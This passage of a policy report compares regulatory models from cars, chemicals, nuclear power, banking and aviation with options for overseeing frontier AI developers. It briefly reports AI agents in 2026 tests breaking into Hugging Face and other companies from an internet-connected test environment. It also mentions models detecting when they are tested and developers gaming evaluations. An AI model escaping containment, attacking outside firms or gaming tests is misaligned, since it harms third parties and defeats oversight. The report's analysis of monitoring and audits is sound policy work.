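Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises, is harder to detect. A case officer who spends six months helping a firm may want it to succeed and so become less critical of it. The higher survival rate of sandbox firms could mean that the FCA chose good firms, that the extra money kept them going, or that officials treated them leniently afterwards. The study can't fully separate these explanations. Capture therefore remains a plausible danger, though there is no direct evidence of it in the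 British case. One precaution is to have officials who did not work on the trial decide whether to authorise the product.

The American Prospect argues that many details of the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) favour applicants, and the bill's procedural rules support this. An agency would have 90 days to decide on a request, with one possible extension of 30 days, and if it missed the deadline the White House office would presume that it had no objection. To refuse, the agency would have to explain how likely each risk was and why it couldn't approve part of the request, so an understaffed agency would find it easier to approve.

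The White House office could apply for a waiver itself and, as Kraus points out, decide its own appeal if an agency refused. The bill's stated purposes are to encourage AI products, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation, and don't include learning about risks. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. That seems a fair description of its reach, though the bill does limit what can be waived.

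### Whether a frontier model fits

Sandboxes mostly suit small firms with one product. Frontier developers already sell their models around the world and don't need a certificate to attract investors. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue would also struggle to meet the FCA's condition that a firm must need the regulator's support.

A general-purpose model is also hard to test on a small scale. A trial of the savings app with a few thousand customers would probably reveal most of its common faults, but the worst uses of a frontier model are much rarer. If one user in a million would try to make a pathogen with it, a trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person. The trial might go perfectly and still give officials almost no information about that danger. They would learn more from experts who tried to misuse the model.

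Limiting the number of customers doesn't limit the harm if a model can act outside the trial. The tests of July 2026 had no customers, yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and compromised a client of another technology company, Modal. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models reached three companies because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The FCA can require a firm to compensate the customers in its trial, but these victims had never agreed to take part.

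No regulator was supervising those tests, and an official with the right skills might have asked someone to check the internet connection. That supports supervising tests, but not relaxing any rules. The SANDBOX Act would also direct agencies' attention to other risks, namely those to health and safety, unfair or deceptive practices, and economic damage, which it defines as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. Stealing another company's data in a break-in might not fall into any of these categories.

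The European scheme also fits frontier models poorly for a legal reason. Article 57 covers finished AI systems, while the AI Office supervises the underlying models under separate articles. It is unclear whether a developer in a national sandbox would be protected from fines for breaching its duties as a model provider.

The strongest argument for a sandbox is that it would give officials practice. They would learn more from watching a developer's staff run a test, seeing what goes wrong and asking for a rerun than from reading the developer's replies to written questions. The AI Office's small enforcement staff could become much better at judging later reports after a few months of this. Developers might also learn earlier what officials consider good enough.

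Officials can get much of this experience without waiving any rules. Some already have access to frontier models through government pre-release testing, although this testing is usually voluntary. A sandbox adds the most when it is used to test a specific use, such as an AI agent that handles insurance claims, or a safety method that nobody yet knows how to regulate.

In a sandbox, the AI Office could invite several developers to test methods for monitoring agents. Officials would plant the same harmful behaviour in each test and see which monitors caught it. The Office could promise not to fine a developer whose monitor failed, as long as the developer fixed it, while keeping every rule on containing the agents in force. The results would give the Office some evidence of its own for deciding what counts as adequate monitoring.

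## Negotiated agreements in cars, chemicals, nuclear power and social media

No agreement with AI developers has run long enough for anyone to measure whether it made models safer. Companies in older industries made similar promises decades ago, and in some of those industries researchers could measure the pollution or count the accidents that followed.

### Cars: one target for a whole industry

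In July 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. This was about a quarter below the 1995 average of 186 grams for new cars sold in the European Union. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009.

The carmakers' agreement was far more precise than most AI pledges. Every carmaker used the same test procedure, and the European Commission planned to collect data from member states so it wouldn't have to rely on the industry's figures. The carmakers also faced a threat of legislation. The European Parliament opposed the agreement in principle and wanted legal limits. According to the Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998), the Commission had undertaken to consider binding rules if the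 talks failed, and intended to do so again if ACEA broke its promise.

However, only the association had a target. Its members agreed to "make every endeavour" to contribute, and the Commission's official reports would not mention individual companies' results, to avoid distorting competition. A company could therefore sell heavier cars and leave the cuts to its rivals without being named in those reports. This is the free-riding that Dawson and Segerson describe.

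The interim target was also too easy. ACEA estimated that its cars would average 165 to 170 grams in 2003, but insisted this was not a commitment. The carmakers could reach that range by cutting 16 to 21 grams in eight years, leaving 25 to 30 grams to cut in the last five. ACEA said new technology would spread slowly at first. Its cars averaged 163.7 grams in 2003, slightly better than the estimate, but steady progress from 186 to 140 would have brought them to about 158. The Commission had promised a thorough review if ACEA missed the range, so beating it removed the clearest reason for one.

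Officials were also slow to publish the data. In *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, the campaign group Transport & Environment complained that the figures for 2004 would appear about 20 months after the year ended.

ACEA's cars averaged 153.3 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). The carmakers had cut emissions by about 18% instead of the agreed 25%, and nobody paid a fine because the agreement had no penalty.

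By then the Commission had acted on its threat, announcing in February 2007 that it would propose a law. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set the new average at 130 grams, which applied to 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target, adjusted for the mass of its cars, and the Commission had to publish each manufacturer's results. Manufacturers could still meet their targets jointly by forming a pool, but one of them had to take responsibility for any fine.

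The fine per car was €5 for the first gram above the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A manufacturer that sold a million cars in 2015 and missed its target by five grams would have owed €235 per car, or €235 million. From 2019 every gram cost €95, so the same miss would have cost €475 million. The Commission had to impose the fine and, unlike under the AI Act, didn't have to prove negligence.

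Official emissions fell much faster once the law was expected. The figures below cover new cars from all manufacturers, and the 2015 figure comes from the European Environment Agency.

| Period | Official average (g/km) | Fall per year (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 186 to 172 | 2.8 |
| 2000–2007 | 172 to 159 | 1.9 |
| 2007–2008 | 159 to 154 | 5.2 |
| 2008–2015 | 154 to 120 | 4.9 |

The law was one of several causes. In *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), Transport & Environment attributed the fuel-saving models of 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions. The recession may also have helped, though the Commission found no substantial move to smaller cars that year. Buyers had also been switching to diesel, which rose from 31% of new cars in 2000 to 51% in 2008. That switch explains only one to three grams of the 19-gram fall over those years,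 by a rough calculation from the Commission's averages.

The bigger problem is that these figures come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars on the road emitted about 9% more than their official figures in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015. If so, average emissions on the road fell by only about 8% between those years, while the official average fell by 30%. The fines probably improved test results more than they reduced real emissions. A law that fined AI developers for poor test scores could have a similar effect, especially since some models can detect when they are being tested.

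### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

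Members agreed to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on pollution. As King and Lenox (2000) note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a company that had to reduce its waste could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust law, which often restricts how far competitors can punish each other.

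King and Lenox used the mandatory reports on toxic emissions that American plants filed with the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had more to gain from looking respectable.

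Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly difference was small, about 6% of the usual spread between firms. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left. In a separate comparison, non-members' yearly emissions cuts sped up by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' sped up by about two. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were still getting cleaner, but King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme was the reason.

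A fair test has to separate the effect of joining from the effect of being the kind of firm that joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, did this partly by looking at a firm's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, so Dow's plant in Louisiana is more likely to end up in the programme even though nothing has changed there. If plants that enter this way pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is a more likely cause than the firm's character.

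The study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap associated with membership equalled roughly four years of reductions.

The exact figure is uncertain, partly because the method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the firm's other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft with a smaller sample, found no reduction in the average plant's pollution relative to output. Only some versions of its analysis found an increase, which was 7% to 9% for air pollution. None of these analyses found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

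Membership does appear to have reduced accidents, though the size of the estimated reduction depends heavily on the method. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be roughly 15% from the same starting point. Membership probably helped with accidents because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and hurts its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If the same is true of AI, voluntary codes will work better against failures that embarrass a developer than against dangers it can pass on to others.

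The association later added outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed certification from outside auditors, so a company could no longer ignore the codes it had signed and still report good results for itself.

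However, the auditors certify how a company manages its risks, not how much it pollutes, so a certified plant can still be dirtier than its neighbours. The studies of pollution and accidents described here stop in 2001 or earlier, so they can't show whether certification helped. Lenox attributed most of the industry's improvement to public pressure and more efficient production. The public could press any company, member or not, because the government published each plant's emissions.

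### Nuclear power: inspection by people who share the risk

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They promised to run their plants to the institute's standards, which are higher than the legal minimum.

About every two years, a team from the institute spends roughly two weeks at each plant. It includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who watch the operators at work and compare them with the best they have seen elsewhere. The plant then receives a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on the team's findings. The institute shows the ratings to the assembled chief executives at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose own businesses could suffer from its mistakes. The institute doesn't publish the ratings. Secrecy makes staff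 more willing to talk about problems, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the institute is strict enough.

A poor rating also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The institute can therefore put financial pressure on a plant without the power to fine it.

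The institute is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The threat of a shutdown matters because embarrassment doesn't always make a plant improve. The institute spent years privately criticising the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the owner's top executives left the following year.

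An accident at one nuclear plant threatened every operator. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered expensive changes at reactors across the country, and public opposition to all of them grew. Operators also share the cost of an accident. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that private insurers offer only $500 million of cover. He describes the next layer as government insurance, but under federal law the operators themselves pay for it after an accident. Each can now owe more than $150 million per reactor for a disaster at someone else's plant, though the amount was far smaller in 1979.

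Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the early 1990s. But every operator had joined at about the same time, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same years. Both bodies can also miss serious faults. They had been visiting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years when workers there found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

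King and Lenox say the institute did better than Responsible Care because it had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish a company that cheated. Limited competition probably also made the inspections easier to accept, because a utility lost little when a visitor from another region learned how it ran its control room.

### Should AI companies regulate each other?

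Thomas proposes a similar body for frontier AI, but with a legal basis that the nuclear institute lacks. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Membership is compulsory, and industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. It can fine brokers or ban them for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Such bodies are called self-regulatory organisations, although government supervision makes them closer to co-regulation.

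Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's regulator. Congress would also require every developer above certain thresholds to join the Forum. Each member would have a seat on the Forum's board alongside independent directors, and laboratories would lend the Forum safety researchers to help write audit rules. Important rules would need the agency's approval and a period of public comment. Minor ones, such as an updated benchmark, would take effect immediately, but the agency could suspend them.

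If a model scored above the forum's threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, the forum could demand more safeguards or block the model. If the developer released it anyway, the forum could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law.

This plan would solve two problems that the White House Accord leaves open. Obeying the rules wouldn't put a careful developer behind a careless one, because both would have to follow them. The companies could also agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law. The people writing the rules would know the technology, so they could update the rules faster than Congress can.

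The comparison with FINRA has limits. Thomas expects an AI body to have about a dozen members, and he accepts that this concentrates power. If 12 companies each had a seat on the board, it would need 13 independent directors to have an independent majority. FINRA must have such a majority, but Thomas asks only for a "balance" in the AI version. The immediate rule changes also carry a risk. A company could present a cut in testing from eight weeks to six as a minor adjustment to a protocol, and a model might already be on the market by the time the agency objected.

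Competition is a larger problem. A utility could lend an engineer to inspect another utility's reactor, but OpenAI is unlikely to welcome an Anthropic researcher who wants to examine an unreleased model. FINRA avoids this problem by employing its own examiners, and an AI body would have to do the same. Thomas argues that industry funding would let such a body pay market salaries, which government agencies can't.

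The plan's main weakness is that if the government can't hire enough experts to regulate AI directly, the supervising agency may not have enough to judge the forum's rules either. The NRC could check the nuclear institute's work because it had its own inspectors. Thomas suggests that the AI agency might be able to sue a developer when the forum fails to act, but treats this as optional. The plan should require that power, along with a technical staff that doesn't depend on the forum for information. Otherwise it gives a dozen companies legal power over their own industry, under a supervisor that can't tell whether they are using it well.

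Thomas admits that the financial model has had failures, including Bernie Madoff's fraud, but says the SEC has repeatedly found that the model's advantages outweigh its weaknesses. FINRA also receives complaints from customers who lose money, a source of information that an AI body would often lack.

### Social media: from code to law

In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a European code on disinformation. They promised, among other things, to cut off advertising money to people who spread it, label political advertisements, close fake accounts and help researchers. The companies reported on their own progress and faced no penalty for breaking the code. The European Commission reviewed the code in 2020 and found that companies applied it inconsistently and had no common indicators for comparing them.

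The stronger version of the code, from June 2022, had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The large platforms agreed to report regularly on a common set of indicators. But each signatory chose which commitments to accept and could leave at any time. Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October 2022 and later renamed X, left in May 2023. The Commission had no power under the code to penalize it for leaving.

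Three months later, the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. It requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In 2025 the Commission and the national regulators made the disinformation code a formal code of conduct under the law, effective 1 July. Signatories now need an independent audit each year of whether they keep the commitments they accepted. As with the code for general-purpose AI, following the disinformation code doesn't prove that a company obeys the law. If a platform refuses to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission may count this against it.

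Some companies reacted by promising less. In January 2025, before the change took effect, Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's commitments on fact-checking. California's law gives AI developers the same reason to make their frameworks vaguer, but the European law at least imposes duties that remain when a company withdraws a commitment.

The Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million. The fine had nothing to do with leaving the code, and it did not punish X for failing to remove disinformation. It rested on breaches of three articles:

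- Article 25 forbids platforms to deceive users through the design of their services. X sold its blue "verified" badge to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were.
- Article 39 requires a searchable public archive of advertisements. The Commission found that X's archive lacked important information and was hard to use.
- Article 40(12) requires platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. X's terms prohibited them from collecting it independently, and its procedures put further obstacles in their way.

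The code that Twitter left had covered transparent advertising and access for researchers. Leaving it did not free Twitter from those obligations in the end, because legislators had written similar ones into law. On the same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its advertising archive, which shows that a company can still negotiate once a specific duty exists.

It is much harder to say whether the code reduced disinformation. People disagree about what counts as disinformation, most of it is legal, and the platforms hold the data researchers would need to measure it. The three breaches in the X case were easier to prove because officials could examine the badge, the archive and the terms of service directly. Similarly checkable duties for AI developers might include a minimum period of access for outside testers or a public register of incidents.

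### Which conditions AI developers meet

King thinks successful self-regulation needs an outside power that can discipline members and an impartial way to judge whether they comply. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says the better programmes also give members a place to negotiate new rules.

Frontier developers already have such places in the Frontier Model Forum and the European code's taskforce. There are also few frontier developers, as there were few nuclear operators, so each can watch the others. In the European Union, the European Commission provides outside discipline, although it has yet to use its strongest powers. American developers face no federal regulator like the NRC, and California's fines are too small to substitute for one.

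Frontier AI developers share some of the risk from each other's mistakes. After the Hugging Face attack, European and American officials questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI, partly because of Anthropic's own incidents. A catastrophe at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. But no law makes a developer pay for a rival's accident, and the developer might even gain the rival's customers. Legislators could strengthen the shared interest in safety with a compensation pool like the nuclear industry's, which would give each developer a direct financial reason to care how the others test their models.

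Frontier AI developers are furthest from meeting the condition of impartial judgement. European officials could average the emissions of millions of cars, and King and Lenox could look up the toxic releases of thousands of plants. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, and most of the available evidence comes from the developers. They also compete much harder than the nuclear utilities did, so they are unlikely to let rivals inspect unreleased models, and someone else will have to do it.

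## Binding rules that rely on the firm's own measurements: banks and aircraft

Banks and aircraft makers can't opt out of safety regulation, and their regulators have inspectors and can shut down a bank or ground a plane. Yet regulators in both industries have let companies make many of the measurements that determine what the rules require of them.

### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank lends money that it has mostly borrowed from depositors and others. The rest is capital, which comes from shareholders and absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Governments often rescue failing banks, which tempts banks to operate with too little capital, so regulators set a minimum. Capital usually costs a bank more than debt, so a lower minimum saves it money.

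The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards. Its 1988 accord gave each broad type of asset a fixed risk weight. A company loan had a weight of 100%, and a bank needed capital worth 8% of its weighted assets, so a €100 million loan required €8 million of capital, however risky the company was. Riskier companies pay more interest, which gave banks a reason to prefer lending to them.

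The second accord, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks replace the fixed weights with weights based on their own estimates. A bank builds a statistical model to predict the chance that a borrower will default within a year. The bank has to show its supervisor that the model works and that the bank has already used it for three years. Once the supervisor approves the model, a standard formula turns each estimate into a risk weight.

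*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives some results of this formula. If a company has a 0.54% chance of default, the weight is 76%, and an unsecured loan of €100 million requires about €6.1 million of capital. If the bank's model puts the chance at 0.38%, the weight falls to 65% and the bank needs €5.2 million. If capital costs 8 percentage points a year more than debt, the lower estimate saves the bank about €72,000 a year on this loan, or €72 million a year on €100 billion of similar loans.

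### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, only 45 adopted the model-based approach, but they made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks could have some loans under its models and others under fixed weights. The banks estimated default risk for both groups, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for the loans under the models.

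| Average, 2008–2012 | Estimate set the capital | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks predicted about a third fewer defaults than occurred on loans where a low estimate saved them capital, and slightly too many on the other loans. The financial crisis can't easily explain the difference, because it affected both groups.

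The two groups might still have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two banks in the same year, only one of which had moved the loan to its model. Estimates of the same company's chance of default were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital.

The errors were also largest where they reduced the capital requirement most. Under the formula, a small cut in the estimated default rate has the largest effect for very safe borrowers. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. The banks needed €1.9 of capital for every €100 of these loans, but would have needed €6.1 at the actual rate. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same company. Across all unsecured lending under the models,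 using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The higher interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they reported. This evidence is weaker than the default figures, because the researchers worked out the rates from repayment records and company accounts for a small part of the sample. The banks may also have underestimated the risk innocently. The bank with the most optimistic model of a company may offer it the best terms and win the loan, so the loans each bank makes will tend to be those it has misjudged.

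Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Supervisors would probably have noticed if estimates for existing borrowers had fallen when their loans moved to the new approach, and those estimates didn't fall. The errors were concentrated in new loans, where staff could perhaps leave out unfavourable impressions of a company's management without changing the approved model. Supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time and didn't see the interest rates on individual loans.

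### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision mostly chose to limit how much a bank can gain from its own models rather than abolish them. The committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains the main limit, called the output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standard weights. If the total from the models is less than 72.5% of the standard total, the bank must use the 72.5% figure instead.

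Suppose the standard weights give €100 billion and a bank's own models give €60 billion. The bank has to use €72.5 billion, so its required capital, at 8%, rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. The committee also set minimum values for estimates of default risk and banned banks from using their own models for some assets, including shares. A separate rule requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, regardless of how safe the bank judges them to be.

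The floor makes the requirement less precise. If the bank's models were right, it now holds €1 billion more than its risks warrant. The bank also gains less from choosing safer borrowers, because replacing a shaky company with a solid one doesn't lower the requirement if both have the same standard weight. The 1988 accord had the same flaw. The floor also leaves some room for low estimates, since a bank whose honest total is €90 billion could report €75 billion without triggering it.

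Disputes over the level of the floor delayed the agreement by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. Countries were then slow to apply it. The European Union began in 2025 with a floor of 50%, which is due to rise to 72.5% in 2030. Britain plans to start in 2027. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that new American proposals would not apply the floor to trading risks for which banks may still use models.

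### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every new American airliner, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own staff. At Boeing, these employees are called authorized representatives. Boeing pays them, and they check its designs against FAA requirements on the agency's behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

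Congress's most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

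Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA looked at MCAS. In 2013 its employees planned to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might require more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 another representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

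The FAA also misunderstood what it was approving. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, the FAA let Boeing remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed to the removal didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

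Authorized representatives work for the company they check, which makes independence difficult. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Democratic staff wrote the House report in harsh language, but an international team of aviation authorities had already concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. Good Morning America reported that the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, denied that the system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

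Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. If so, the rules were inadequate. The committee accepted that Boeing had no duty to share the 10-second result, so a company could comply with a strict licensing system and still withhold the most important fact.

Congress changed the law in December 2020 but kept delegation. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter a plane's flight path without a command from the crew, and how it might fail. The FAA approves each employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them can face fines. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain safety findings. In 2024, an expert panel created under the law found that Boeing had made interference harder, but that the company's structure still made retaliation possible.

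The FAA also imposed a much simpler requirement, that MCAS use data from two sensors before the planes could fly again, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). This protects passengers from a faulty sensor even if Boeing's estimate of how pilots will react is wrong.

### When AI developers measure their own models

Frontier developers run most of the evaluations on which the European code and the American state laws depend. Like the banks, they can save money if the results are favourable. For example, a developer might have to add costly safeguards if its model correctly answers at least half the questions on a test of laboratory skills. The model might score 45% with one attempt at each question, and 60% with ten attempts and a search tool. Both scores would be accurate, but only the first would let the developer release the model without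 the safeguards.

How an AI model is classified matters as much as how MCAS was classified. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards because its own tests and experts had found that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI made the classification and also benefited from it, though that doesn't show that it skewed its findings.

Researchers could check the banks' predictions against thousands of actual defaults, which AI regulators can't do for catastrophes. But regulators could still look for places where a developer's commercial conduct contradicts its safety reports, as in the interest-rate comparison. If a developer tells officials that its model can't work alone for long but tells customers that it can run a project for days, officials have good reason to ask for the underlying tests.

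### What could serve as a floor for AI

A floor for AI would set minimum safeguards that apply whatever a developer's own evaluations show. Those evaluations could add to the developer's duties or reduce them, but not below the minimum.

Training computation is the easiest basis for such a floor. The EU and California already use it to decide which companies their laws cover. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and officials could compare the figure with the company's chips and electricity use. But computation is a poor measure of danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched two years later with about 10²⁵. A fixed threshold would then miss dangerous new models while still covering older, larger ones that had become comparatively harmless.

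Regulators could instead give every model the same test under the same conditions, including the same tools and number of attempts. This would stop developers from choosing the most flattering method. However, developers could still train their models to do well on the test without making them much safer. Europe's carmakers did something similar with laboratory emissions tests. Behn and colleagues similarly doubt that risk models designed by supervisors would have solved the problem in banking, because banks would have adapted their behaviour to those models too.

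Required security measures depend least on what the developer reports about its model. A rule might limit access to model weights and require developers to cut test environments off from the internet. Inspectors could check both, and cutting off internet access might have prevented Anthropic's models from reaching three outside companies during tests. But such measures don't stop a paying customer from misusing a model, and a developer that publishes its weights can't keep them secret. The measures would also burden a developer whose large model was harmless.

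The most workable minimum rule would probably require every developer that uses more than a set amount of computation to isolate its tests and protect its model weights, whatever its own evaluations found. A standard test could then trigger further safeguards. A mistaken evaluation could still do harm, but the developer would keep some protection because a good score would never remove the basic safeguards.

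The main objection is that crude rules work poorly when technology changes quickly. Bank loans work much as they did in 1988, and even there the fixed weights encouraged banks to choose riskier borrowers. An AI rule could become outdated much faster, like the imagined law that would have tied developers to an old training method. Companies might then spend money on a measure that no longer helped, and officials might take compliance as proof of safety. Behn and colleagues found evidence for simpler rules where regulators can't detect misreporting, but didn't weigh the benefits against the lost precision.

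This is a good reason to limit the floor to precautions that are likely to stay useful, such as isolating tests, and to give thresholds an expiry date. The banking timetable would be far too slow, since regulators agreed on the output floor in 2017 and it won't reach its full level in the EU until 2030. An AI regulator would need the power to revise a floor within months, although each revision would give developers another chance to argue for a lower one.

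## How outsiders can check a developer's claims

Even a heavy fine deters little if nobody can prove a breach. Outsiders can look for breaches by testing a developer's model, auditing the company, working inside it or listening to its employees. These methods reveal different problems, and most require the developer's cooperation.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Anthropic let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before releasing the model in September 2026. METR (2026) used an API, which let it send requests to the model from outside the company, and set five tasks to judge whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. The tests were not meant to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds.

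A test like this can show what a model can do, but little about how the company handles it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious damage inside a company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

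An audit examines a developer's procedures. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that an automated monitor will check everything its internal agents do. An auditor could sample the logs, find out whether the monitor was running and ask who read its alerts. Much of this is ordinary audit work that doesn't require expertise in AI.

A monitor can run continuously and still miss every attack. Testing it requires someone to stage harmful behaviour and check whether the monitor detects it. According to an OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company has already done one such exercise with METR and has provisionally agreed to another. An audit without such tests would have the same weakness as the chemical industry's certificates, which show that a plant has a management system but not that the plant is clean.

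### The first compulsory audits

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in July 2026. The law largely copies those of California and New York, but it also requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that this duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

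Auditors must check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The developer must also send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

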